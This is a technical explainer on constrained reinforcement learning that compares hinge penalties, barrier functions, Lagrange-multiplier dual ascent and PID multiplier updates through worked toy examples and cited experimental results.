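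In the cosine problem, a weight of 1 is above the Lagrange multiplier of 0.75, so the constrained optimum is a local optimum of the penalised problem. If gradient training starts with sin x slightly above 0.6, sin x returns to 0.6. If it starts with sin x above 0.71, x moves to π/2 and stays there. Raising the weight to 3 moves this boundary to 0.95 but does not remove it, so the result still depends on where training starts.

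Burke shows that a finite weight works locally if and only if the problem is *calm*, meaning that loosening the limit slightly improves the nearby optimum by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the limit.

Zero-tolerance limits can fail this test. Suppose the cost in SPEED were x² and the limit 0, so the robot had to stand still. Loosening the limit to 0.01 would allow a speed of 0.1 and a reward of 0.99, or 99 per unit of extra cost, and this rate would grow without bound as the change shrank. Under a hinge penalty of weight κ, the robot moves at 5/(1 + κ), so no finite weight makes it stop. With the limit at 0.01, the Lagrange multiplier is 49, and any higher hinge weight keeps the robot at the correct speed, 0.1. According to Burke, under mild conditions, almost every small change to a limit restores calmness in this way.

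### Hinges on a critic's predictions

A recent application uses hinges to train a critic. Yang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider systems that learn from a fixed dataset without taking new actions. Their critic learns two quantities: Q(s, a), the future reward after action a in state s, and V(s), the future reward from state s if the system acts well. The correct values are the smallest numbers that satisfy two inequalities for every state and action in the data:

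Q(s, a) ≥ r + γ E[V(s′)]  and  V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)

Here r is the expected reward and s′ is the next state. Yang and colleagues replace each inequality with a hinge penalty. They prove that the solution stays the same if each weight is strictly larger than the largest Lagrange multiplier for its type of inequality. Line 3 of the proof holds because the original problem is a linear program. Requiring the weights to be strictly larger rules out ties. The result applies to a table with a separate entry for each state and action.

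The neural-network version, ALBUM, adds a hinge penalty that compares each prediction with the rewards over several steps of recorded data. ALBUM averaged a 43.4% success rate on simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, about the same as the 43.6% achieved by the best of ten earlier methods.

When the hinge weights were too small, predictions fell far too low, because the objective pushes all predictions down and the hinges have to push them back up. On a maze task, Yang and colleagues removed the multi-step hinge, which left an upward push of 0.013 against a downward push of 0.15. Some predictions fell to around −1,000,000, although the true values had to lie between −200 and 200.

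Without the multi-step hinge, raising the remaining weights stopped the predictions from diverging, but the success rate reached only 4.2%, compared with 92.5% for the full method. The exactness proof does not need this hinge, because the one-step inequalities already imply the multi-step constraint. Training still needed it to succeed, because an exact penalty has the correct optimum but does not ensure that training reaches it.

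### What an oversized weight costs

Nobody knows the required weight before training. In SPEED, any weight of 4 or more puts the optimum at exactly 3, but a very large weight may still be unsafe because training moves in steps of finite size.

Suppose each step changes the speed by 0.01 times the slope of the penalised score. With κ = 6, the slope just above the limit is 4 − 6 = −2, so a step lowers the speed by 0.02, and the speed stays within a few hundredths of the limit. With κ = 100, the slope is −96, so one step cuts the speed from 3 to 2.04. The speed then takes about 20 steps to climb back before it drops again. The robot spends most of its training well below the limit and loses reward.

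A squared hinge has a similar problem. It needs a weight of about 100 to bring the excess down to 0.02, and at that weight a step size above about 0.01 makes the speed swing back and forth across the limit.

In reinforcement learning, a large weight also magnifies errors in the estimated cost. P3O estimates the cost of a new policy from states that the old policy visited, and the estimate gets worse as the two policies move apart. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error grows in proportion to

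κ m √δ,

where m is the number of limits and δ is the KL divergence between the policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the designer doubles κ, an update must reduce δ to a quarter to keep this error the same, so learning has to proceed in smaller steps. The weight multiplies chance variation in the measured cost in the same way.

The weight should therefore be above the correct Lagrange multiplier, but not far above it. Zhang and colleagues suggest two ways of setting it. The program can start with a low weight and multiply it by a constant factor at each step of an update, up to a cap. Or it can rescale the reward and cost advantages to similar sizes, after which a single fixed weight gave good results across their tasks.

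Rescaling helps because the Lagrange multiplier depends on the units of the constrained quantity. If SPEED used units a hundred times smaller, the limit would be 300 and the correct multiplier would be 0.04. A weight that works for one constrained quantity may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

By the theorem, the threshold for P3O's weight is finite whenever the optimal Lagrange multiplier is finite. This contradicts the objection in *e-COP* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) that P3O needs arbitrarily large weights. In practice, though, the designer has to find the threshold by trial and error.

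### Penalties that act before the limit

A more common objection is that a hinge penalty has no effect until the robot has broken the limit. Its slope is zero at a speed of 2.99, just as it is at 1. In SPEED with κ = 6, the slope of the score drops from +4 to −2 as the speed crosses 3. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that this switch causes sharp changes in behaviour near the limit during training.

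*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) illustrates the objection with a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs close to the water, where a small disturbance could make the robot fall in. A penalty that starts only after a breach gives the robot no incentive to keep its distance. But too strong an incentive could keep it from reaching the rock.

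#### Logarithmic barriers

The logarithmic barrier is the classic penalty that takes effect before the limit is reached. Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), which Liu, Ding and Liu introduced in 2020, adds one to PPO. In theory, it should produce cautious policies, as it does in SPEED, but IPO often ended above the limit in two later comparisons.

In one comparison, Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (*P2BPO*) trained IPO on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25. It finished above the limit on seven, with a cost of 143 on the worst. In the other, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, 2026), IPO exceeded the limit on three of four walking and running tasks, by 3% to 9%.

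A likely reason is that the barrier works only inside the limit. Beyond it, the program would be taking the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. If the program keeps using the slope formula in SPEED, 10 − 2x − 1/(3 − x), it gets +13.8 at a speed of 3.1, which pushes the robot further over the limit. As Zhang and colleagues point out, IPO needs a feasible policy to start from, and an untrained network may not provide one.

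Yang and colleagues fix this with an extended barrier, in a method called PCPO. (Other papers use the same abbreviation for an older, projection-based method.) Their penalty has one parameter, τ:

- for g ≤ −1/τ², it is −(1/τ) log(−g);
- for larger g, it is a straight line with slope τ that joins the curve smoothly.

The penalty is therefore a logarithmic barrier in the safe region and behaves like a linear hinge beyond it. As with a hinge, its maximum slope must exceed the optimal Lagrange multiplier. In SPEED, τ = 2 gives a speed of 4, the same as a hinge of weight 2, while τ = 5 gives 2.95 and τ = 10 gives 2.98.

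The early warning reduces the reward. Yang and colleagues bound the gap from the true optimum by m/τ, plus a term for an exploration bonus that PCPO gives near the limit. With τ = 10 and no bonus, the bound in SPEED is 0.1, and the actual loss is 0.0994. A larger τ reduces the loss but makes the slope change more abruptly, until the penalty is almost a hinge again.

On the four walking and running tasks, PCPO ended between 3% and 6% below each limit. It earned the highest reward among the methods whose average cost stayed within the limit. The table gives its results beside those of IPO:

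| Task | Limit | PCPO cost | PCPO reward | IPO cost | IPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 239 | 1342 | 247 | 1096 |
| Walker | 333 | 313 | 3572 | 344 | 3138 |
| Ant | 465 | 449 | 3752 | 505 | 3966 |
| HalfCheetah | 450 | 432 | 3747 | 476 | 3835 |

These results are good, but they don't show whether the early warning itself is better than a hinge, because the comparison did not include a plain linear hinge and the exploration bonus may account for part of the reward. Yang and colleagues also raise the objection against the Lagrange multiplier, which they describe as inactive below the limit. That description fits a hinge better, since a positive multiplier rewards every unit below the limit.

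#### Smooth hinges

IP3O, the method of Hazra and colleagues, replaces the hinge with a function called CELU, which comes from neural-network design:

- for g ≥ 0, CELU(g) = g;
- for g < 0, CELU(g) = α (exp(g/α) − 1).

Above the limit, the penalty is the same as a linear hinge. Below it, CELU is negative, so subtracting it from the reward gives a bonus for staying safe. The bonus levels off at κα, so the robot can't keep increasing it by moving further from the limit.

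Hazra and colleagues state the same theorem for this penalty, with any weight at or above the correct price. SPEED is a counterexample. The slope of the penalty at the limit is κ, so if κ is above 4, the robot gains by slowing down further. The table gives the best speed for several settings:

| Weight κ | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 2.96 | 2.84 | 2.72 |
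| 20 | 2.85 | 2.34 | 1.85 |

With the CELU penalty, the robot moves at the correct speed only when the weight κ equals λ*. A larger weight makes it more cautious, whereas under a linear hinge a larger weight would leave the optimum unchanged. At κ = 20 and α = 1, the robot's reward is about 15, down from 21. The error in the proof by Hazra and colleagues is in the safe region, where they assume that κ CELU(g) is at least λ* g. This is false just below the limit whenever κ is above λ*. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the penalty restricts the reward, because it keeps changing the policy after the cost has fallen below the limit.

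Hazra and colleagues used a weight of 20 and a limit of 25 in all their experiments, and set α separately for each group of tasks. IP3O had the fewest violations overall on running tasks with a speed limit and on tasks with simple balls and cars, though its reward was slightly lower on the ball and car tasks. On the Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, they chose α = 0.1 and got much better rewards, but the policy often broke the limit.

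A separate test on two running robots showed the same trade-off. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the reward but led to frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 improved safety only slightly. The designer therefore has to tune α as well as the weight, and the best value depends on the task.

Dey and colleagues smooth the corner with a different function, softplus:

(1/β) log(1 + exp(βg))

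A larger β makes the smoothed penalty more like a hinge. Its slope at the limit is one half, so with a weight κ the optimum is exactly at the limit only if κ is twice the correct Lagrange multiplier. Smoothing can therefore lead to a breach as well as to over-caution. In SPEED with β = 10, a weight of 6 gives a speed of 3.06, which is over the limit, and a weight of 20 gives 2.87, which is lower than it needs to be.

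Dey and colleagues compared several values of β on a task with a running humanoid robot. At β = 1, the cost oscillated and the reward was low. At β = 100, the cost fluctuated close to the limit, as they expected from a hinge. At β = 10, the cost was steadier and the reward was higher, which supports the idea that a sharp corner makes training less stable. They found a suitable β by binary search, so the smoother penalty needed extra training runs.

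#### A margin or a multiplier

A designer who only wants to keep some distance from the limit can use an ordinary hinge with a tighter limit, like the back-offs in the bioreactor. In SPEED, a linear hinge with its corner at 2.85 gives a speed of 2.85 at every weight above 4.3. CELU gives the same speed at κ = 20 and α = 0.1, but changing either number changes the speed. The margin is easier to choose than κ and α because it has the same units as the cost. However, tightening the limit does not soften the corner, so it cannot prevent swings caused by the sudden change of slope.

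Agnihotri and colleagues start the penalty below the limit without moving the optimum. They combine a multiplier λ with a squared penalty of weight β, a form of augmented Lagrangian, so that the penalty begins at an excess of −λ/β. With λ = 4 and β = 10 in SPEED, it begins at a speed of 2.6. Its slope then rises smoothly to 4 at the limit, so the best speed is still 3. This works only because 4 is the correct value of λ, which training has to find.

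## Letting the weight adjust itself with a Lagrange multiplier

A hinge penalty gives the right policy if its weight is above the correct Lagrange multiplier, but nobody knows that value before training. The Lagrangian approach finds it during training. The program starts with a low multiplier, usually zero, as the penalty per unit of excess, and measures the limited quantity under the resulting policy. It then raises the multiplier if that quantity is above the limit and lowers the multiplier if the quantity is below it.

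### The dual problem

Suppose training could find, for any multiplier λ, the policy with the highest Lagrangian, L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ g(π). That highest value is the *dual function*:

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

For every multiplier λ, D(λ) is an upper bound on the reward of the best feasible policy, π*. Since π* has an excess of zero or less, its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward, and D(λ) is the largest Lagrangian of any policy. The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound.

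In SPEED, the best speed at multiplier λ is 5 − λ/2 for any λ up to 10. Putting this speed into the Lagrangian gives

D(λ) = 25 − 2λ + λ²/4

The bound is 25 at λ = 0, the reward without a limit. It falls to 21 at λ = 4 and rises back to 25 at λ = 8. The lowest bound, 21, equals the reward at the best permitted speed, and λ = 4 is the correct weight.

To move towards the lowest point, the program needs the slope of D. Raising λ slightly changes the score directly, through the term −λ g, and indirectly, because the best policy shifts. The indirect effect is negligible for a small change, since the policy is already at the top of its own score, where the curve is flat. (Economists call this the envelope theorem.) The slope is therefore −g, the negative of the excess. A step of size η down this slope, with a floor at zero, gives the update:

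new λ = max(0, old λ + η g)

The program only has to measure the cost and subtract the limit. Many textbooks minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward, which flips the sign of the dual function. The same update then climbs the function, so it is called *dual ascent*.

### Three step sizes in SPEED

Suppose the robot always moves at the best speed for the current multiplier, and the program then updates the multiplier. Starting from zero, the multiplier and the speed develop like this:

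| Round | Step size 1 | Step size 3 | Step size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | λ = 0, speed 5 | λ = 0, speed 5 | λ = 0, speed 5 |
| 1 | λ = 2, speed 4 | λ = 6, speed 2 | λ = 10, speed 0 |
| 2 | λ = 3, speed 3.5 | λ = 3, speed 3.5 | λ = 0, speed 5 |
| 3 | λ = 3.5, speed 3.25 | λ = 4.5, speed 2.75 | λ = 10, speed 0 |
| 4 | λ = 3.75, speed 3.13 | λ = 3.75, speed 3.13 | λ = 0, speed 5 |

With step size 1, the multiplier approaches 4 from below, so the robot is slightly over the limit throughout. With step size 3, the multiplier alternately overshoots and undershoots 4, by less each time. With step size 5, the robot alternates forever between full speed and standing still.

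The excess is 2 − λ/2, so each update with step size η multiplies λ − 4 by 1 − η/2. This factor is 1/2 when η = 1 and −1/2 when η = 3. The multiplier gets closer to 4 only if the factor is between −1 and 1, so η must be below 4. When η = 4, λ alternates between 0 and 8. When η = 2, λ reaches the correct value of 4 in a single step.

In general, if the excess falls by b for each unit of λ, the threshold is 2/b. This threshold depends heavily on the units of the cost. If SPEED measured cost in units 100 times smaller, the excess would be 100 times larger and the correct λ 100 times smaller, so b would be 10,000 times larger and the threshold would drop from 4 to 0.0004. A step size that works when the cost is a count of collisions may therefore be useless when it is a count of tokens.

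### The hinge as a capped price

The two methods are closely related, because a hinge penalty is itself the result of choosing a multiplier:

κ max(0, g) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ κ of λ g

If g is positive, λg is largest at λ = κ, which gives κg. If g is negative, it is largest at λ = 0, which gives zero. Maximising reward minus a hinge penalty is therefore the same as solving

max over π of [ min over 0 ≤ λ ≤ κ of L(π, λ) ]

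A hinge penalty is a Lagrangian whose multiplier is capped at κ and adjusts immediately. The multiplier is zero below the limit and jumps to κ as soon as the policy crosses it. Under dual ascent, the multiplier changes gradually and has no cap unless the designer adds one.

A capped multiplier can fail in the same way as a hinge whose weight is too low. With a cap of 2 in SPEED, dual ascent with step size 1 raises the multiplier to 2, where the cap stops it. The robot then moves at speed 4, as it does under a hinge of weight 2. A cap of 6 has no effect, because the multiplier settles at 4.

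### What changes when the order is swapped

In the hinge formula, the maximum over policies is on the outside, so the price responds to the policy. Removing the cap gives the original constrained problem:

max over π of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ) ]

For a policy that exceeds the limit, the inner minimum is minus infinity, because λ can grow without bound. For a feasible policy, the minimum is simply the reward. The dual problem swaps the order, so the policy responds to the price:

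min over λ ≥ 0 of [ max over π of L(π, λ) ]

The dual problem's value is at least as high as the original problem's, and the difference is the *duality gap*. In SPEED, both values are 21, so the gap is zero.

The earlier problem of minimising cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.6 does have a gap. The best permitted value of cos x is 0.8, and the dual problem gives a lower bound on this value because the objective is a loss. For a multiplier λ, the bound is the lowest value of the Lagrangian, which is the smaller of 1 − 0.6λ, at x = 0, and 0.4λ, at x = π/2. The highest bound is 0.4, at λ = 1, so the gap is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4.

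Choosing x at random closes this gap. If x is π/2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, sin x averages 0.6, which meets a limit on the average, and cos x averages 0.4. The dual value equals the value of the best mixture that meets this limit.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that mixtures close the gap in every CMDP that meets a few conditions. Their proof describes a policy by its *occupation measure*, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, some third policy has the average of their occupation measures, and therefore the average of their expected rewards and costs. This makes the best expected reward a concave function of the limit, so its graph never lies below a straight line between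 two of its points. By a standard theorem, the gap is then zero.

The conditions are:

- Rewards and costs per step are bounded.
- Some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition).
- The designer allows every randomised policy.

Slater's condition rules out zero-tolerance limits, since no policy can have fewer than zero collisions.

A neural network cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that if it can match any policy to within ε in every state, the dual value falls short of the true optimum by at most

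(B₀ + λB) ε/(1 − γ)

Here B₀ and B are the largest sizes of the reward and the cost per step, and λ is the correct multiplier for the same problem with a slightly tighter limit. With B₀ = B = 1, λ = 4, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 5, while the total reward can reach 100. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most networks in use do not qualify, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

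They tested the theory on a grid with two bridges. The shorter route to the goal used an unsafe bridge, which the policy had to avoid with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each multiplier, the duality gap fell almost to zero. With a single policy-gradient step per update, the gap fell more slowly and settled near zero, and the policy still learned to take the safe bridge. The gap widened when they merged neighbouring cells, which forced the policy to act the same way throughout each merged group. With very coarse merging, the policy could not learn the task.

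The theorem also assumes that the policy has to meet the limit in only one environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) studies policies that have to meet the limit in the worst of several possible environments. It gives an example where the duality gap is positive, but would be zero without uncertainty about the environment. The mixing argument fails in this setting because the worst case for a mixture of two policies need not be the average of their worst cases.

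### When only the average over time is right

A zero gap means that the dual problem has the right value, but not that the program ends with the right policy. In Two Routes, where a trip by B has reward 10 and cost 10 and the limit is 4, the dual function is 10 − 6λ below λ = 1 and 4λ above it. Its lowest value is 4, the reward of the best mixture, at the correct multiplier, λ = 1. But with that multiplier, all mixtures have the same penalized reward, so maximizing it doesn't pick out the best one.

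Dual ascent therefore flips between the two routes. With step size 0.1 and a starting multiplier of 0.7, it repeats this cycle:

| Round | Multiplier | Best policy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | always B | +6 |
| 2 | 1.3 | always A | −4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | always B | +6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | always A | −4 |
| 5 | 1.1 | always A | −4 |

After round 5, the multiplier is back at 0.7. No single round has the right policy, but the robot takes B in two of the five rounds, or exactly 40%. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1 but doesn't stop the flips.

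The average cost approaches the limit because the multiplier keeps a running total of the excesses. As long as the multiplier never hits the floor at zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all excesses so far. If it also stays within a fixed range, the average excess must shrink towards zero over more rounds. The floor discards some of the credit for costs below the limit, so it can only lower the average cost. In SPEED with step size 5, for example, the average speed is 2.5 rather than 3.

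The right average cost does not ensure the best average reward. With step size 4 in SPEED, the speed alternates between 5 and 1. The average speed is 3, but the average reward is 17 instead of 21.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) reports the same flipping in a monitoring task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a place between them. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step. If both multipliers are below 1, the highest-scoring policy spends half its time in the middle. If one multiplier is above 1 and larger than the other, the highest-scoring policy stays in that multiplier's region forever. If both equal 1, all policies score the same. During training, the probability of staying in the first region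 jumped between 0 and 1, while the share of time there averaged one third.

Such ties are common. Without limits, there is always an optimal policy that is deterministic (it never chooses at random), but a CMDP often requires random choices. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even, but only an equally random one gives the opponent nothing to exploit. Likewise, many policies have the top score at the correct multiplier in Two Routes, but only the 40% mixture keeps the multiplier from changing. The post also cites a result that limits how much randomness is needed. In a finite CMDP with n limits, some optimal policy chooses at random in at most n states.

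A designer could avoid randomness by looking for the best deterministic policy. According to the post, if a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, its operator will find it hard to explain or reproduce the result. But even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

#### Averaging the policies

One remedy is to save the policies from training and pick one at random for each episode. In Two Routes, two of the five policies in the cycle take B, so the mixture is correct. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the average has to be over policies, not over network parameters. Averaging the parameters of an "always A" network and an "always B" network may produce a network that does something else. The difficulty is that the designer would have to store every network or find a single network that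 imitates the mixture.

#### Adding the multiplier to the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose making the multiplier an input to the policy. During training, the program draws multipliers at random and trains one network to respond optimally to each. Dual ascent runs only after deployment. The robot acts for a while, the program compares the cost with the limit and updates the multiplier, and the network responds to the new value. In Two Routes, the network would learn to take B when the multiplier is below 1 and A when it is above 1, and the updates would produce the 40% share.

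They prove that the long-run average then meets the limits with probability one. The average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B is the most that a single step can go over or under a limit. The proof assumes that some policy stays strictly within the limits and that each cost measurement is unbiased. In a test with four regions, the robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in the respective regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these requirements.

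The network switches behaviour faster than ordinary training can change it. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the policy and the multiplier together on the monitoring task, the policy changed about 8,000 runs after the multiplier passed 1, because it had to relearn its behaviour each time. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger. State augmentation avoids this delay, but the designer has to train the network on a whole range of multipliers and keep measuring the cost after deployment. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so the method does not suit a limit that must hold in every episode.

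Sootla and colleagues' method adds the remaining allowance to the state and aims to enforce the limit in every episode. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) tracks a similar running total, but it replaces their infinite penalty with a bounded one and goes back to limiting the long-run average.

### Training the policy and the multiplier together

In practice, finding the best policy for each multiplier would take a full training run per update. Most programs instead update both as they go, with smaller steps for the multiplier. The theory behind this comes from Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, who analysed pairs of noisy updates in which one variable moves ever more slowly than the other. The fast variable behaves as if the slow one were fixed, and the slow one behaves as if the fast one had already settled. If k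 counts the updates, the usual conditions on the two step sizes are:

- Each sequence of step sizes adds up to infinity, so neither variable gets stuck too early.
- The squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, so the noise averages out.
- The multiplier's step size divided by the policy's tends to zero.

Step sizes of 1/k for the multiplier and 1/k^0.6 for the policy meet all three. After 10,000 updates, the multiplier's step is about 2.5% of the policy's. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, combined this theory with the envelope theorem to analyse constrained reinforcement learning. More recently, Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, gave a new analysis of the 1997 algorithm.

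*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) applied the idea to deep networks. The method, RCPO, subtracts λ times the cost from the reward at every step and trains an ordinary critic on the result. The critic updates fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. The critic uses discounted costs because they are easier to learn, while the multiplier's update uses the cost that the designer wants to limit.

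Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a feasible policy, though not necessarily the best one. The proof assumes that whenever small changes to the policy can no longer lower its discounted cost, the policy is within the limit. This assumption is plausible for a limit on motor torque, because a robot can always apply none, but less plausible where safe behaviour takes skill.

They tested RCPO on six simulated robots whose average torque had to stay below 25%, and compared it with fixed weights on the whole cost:

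| Robot | Weight 0: torque, reward | Weight 0.1: torque, reward | RCPO: torque, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%, 3364 | 13.6%, 824 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2611 | 15.7%, 866 | 26.0%, 1139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1152 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 26.7%, 1547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313 | 16.6%, 1012 | 15.2%, 1032 |

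A weight of 0.1 was too low for the Swimmer and the Humanoid, and so high for the HalfCheetah that the robot earned no reward. Without a search for the weight, RCPO kept three of the six robots within the limit and exceeded it by at most two percentage points on the other three. But it did poorly on the Walker, where training without any penalty already stayed within the limit and earned more than five times as much reward.

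Implementations often ignore the requirement that the multiplier learn more slowly than the policy. The ICLR blog post *Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a reimplementation of RCPO with PPO on the HalfCheetah robot. The multiplier needed a higher learning rate than the policy, yet the robot learned to walk within the torque limit. However, the two rates are hard to compare because the multiplier's learning rate depends on the units of the cost, and PPO makes several passes over the data for each multiplier update.

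*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises the more basic objection that the multiplier should change faster than the policy, the reverse of the usual order. When the multiplier is slower, it settles but the policy keeps swinging between extremes, as in Two Routes. The post simulates a choice between two actions, where the first is costly but must make up at least half of all choices. With step sizes of 1/√k for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier, the policy kept oscillating. With the step sizes swapped, it converged to one half, although slowly and with swings along the way.

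A fast multiplier can help if it has a cap. When it moves much faster than the policy, it rises to the cap whenever the policy exceeds the limit and falls to zero whenever the policy is below it. The policy is then in effect trained with a hinge penalty on the average cost, which singles out the 40% mixture. The post doesn't fully prove that the fast multiplier converges, and the slow one works well in problems such as SPEED, where each multiplier value has a single best policy.

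A multiplier that adjusts quickly also needs recent cost measurements. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that frequent updates based on stored data, much of it from older versions of the policy, made the multiplier overshoot badly. Waiting for new data reduces this problem but slows learning.

### Constraints, fixed weights and exact penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a multiplier's step size is much easier to choose than a fixed weight, because a poor weight changes the problem being solved, while a poor step size only means solving the intended problem badly. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried the same 20 numbers, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes. None of the weights came within one percentage point of the target,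 but 15 of the step sizes did. The other five were too small for the multiplier to grow in time. At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it.

The grid was coarse, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer one might contain a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15, but they argue that the usable range is narrow. The multiplier added only about 5% to the running time on this task and under 2% on a larger one. A multiplier that never stops growing often means that no policy the network can learn meets the limit.

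A classifier is an easier test than a robot, however. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that results are sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate and starting value. Values that are too high reduce reward, and values that are too low may let the policy exceed the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the multiplier accumulates errors in the measured cost. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that dual ascent can oscillate or diverge. On their cosine problem, it finds the constrained optimum only with damping.

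Their comparison also leaves out the hinge, which they exempt from their criticism. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) restates the exact-penalty theorem for a concave reward and a convex cost. Since every weight above the optimal Lagrange multiplier works, a hinge has a wide range of correct weights, just as dual ascent has a wide range of workable step sizes. The limit also appears explicitly in the hinge penalty, as it does in a constraint.

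*CSPO* (2026) replies that in practice designers often need large weights, which bring noise and over-caution. The objection has some merit, because a designer who does not know the threshold and wants to be safe will tend to choose a weight well above it.

A hinge weight can also adjust itself. *Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) starts with a low weight and raises it whenever the program is outside the limit and making too little progress. One test minimises x² while keeping x at or below −1. The correct multiplier there is 2, and any hinge weight above 2 gives the right answer, so the weight, unlike a multiplier, does not have to reach an exact value. In the test, the weight rose until x settled around −1, and then stopped. Because the rule never lowers the weight, a few noisy measurements early in training could leave it too high for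 the rest of the run.

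## Steadying a multiplier that swings

Plain dual ascent adds every excess to the multiplier, so the multiplier reflects the whole history of training, not just the current policy. In the earlier runs on SPEED, the robot jumped straight to the best speed for each new multiplier. But a neural network changes only a little with each update, and the multiplier keeps growing while the network catches up.

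To see the effect, suppose that in each round the program adds the latest excess to the multiplier (step size 1), and the robot then changes its speed by 0.1 times the slope of the Lagrangian, 10 − 2x − λ:

| Round | Multiplier | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.80 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 4.04 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 2.84 |
| 9 | 5.9 | 2.34 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 2.53 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 3.06 |

The multiplier passes its correct value of 4 in round 3, but the robot is still above the speed limit of 3, so the multiplier keeps growing. By the time the speed drops below the limit, the multiplier has reached 7.1, and the robot slows down far more than it needs to. When the multiplier gets back to 4, the speed is 2.53, so the multiplier keeps falling and the robot breaks the limit again from round 16.

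The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that adding a multiplier to PPO takes little code but can cause this kind of oscillation. One simple remedy that doesn't work well is momentum, which many optimisers use to speed up training. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) found that popular momentum methods can make the overshoot worse. In tests on a support vector machine, these methods never settled on the correct multipliers, even with the best settings from a grid search.

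The other remedy is to reset the multiplier to zero as soon as the policy's cost falls below the limit. This keeps the policy from becoming too cautious, but it requires measuring the cost exactly. If the best policy sits on the limit, some batches will fall below it by chance, and each of them will reset a correct multiplier to zero.

### Proportional, integral and derivative control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a control knob, like the heating power that a thermostat adjusts. Engineers call a controller that responds only to the sum of past errors an integral controller, and this kind of swing is typical of a badly tuned one. Their remedy is the PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. After each batch with average cost C, the program computes

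- the excess, Δ = C − d;
- the running sum, I = max(0, old I + Δ);
- the increase in cost, ∂ = max(0, C − previous C);
- the multiplier, λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

The three gains K_P, K_I and K_D are fixed numbers. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule is plain dual ascent with step size K_I.

Suppose the limit is 25, the average cost has just risen from 30 to 35, and the running sum of the excess, including the latest, is 50. With proportional, integral and derivative gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, the multiplier is 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. If the average cost then falls to 24 in the next batch, the proportional term becomes −0.1, the integral term 0.49 and the derivative term 0, so the multiplier drops to 0.39. With the integral term alone, the multiplier would have gone from 0.50 to 0.49.

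The proportional term responds to the current excess, so it adds pressure early and removes it early. The derivative term responds to a rising cost even while the policy is still within the limit. It stays at zero when the cost falls, because penalizing a decrease would slow the return to safety. The integral term is still necessary because the excess is zero and the cost is steady at the optimum, so only the running sum of the excess can keep the multiplier at the correct value.

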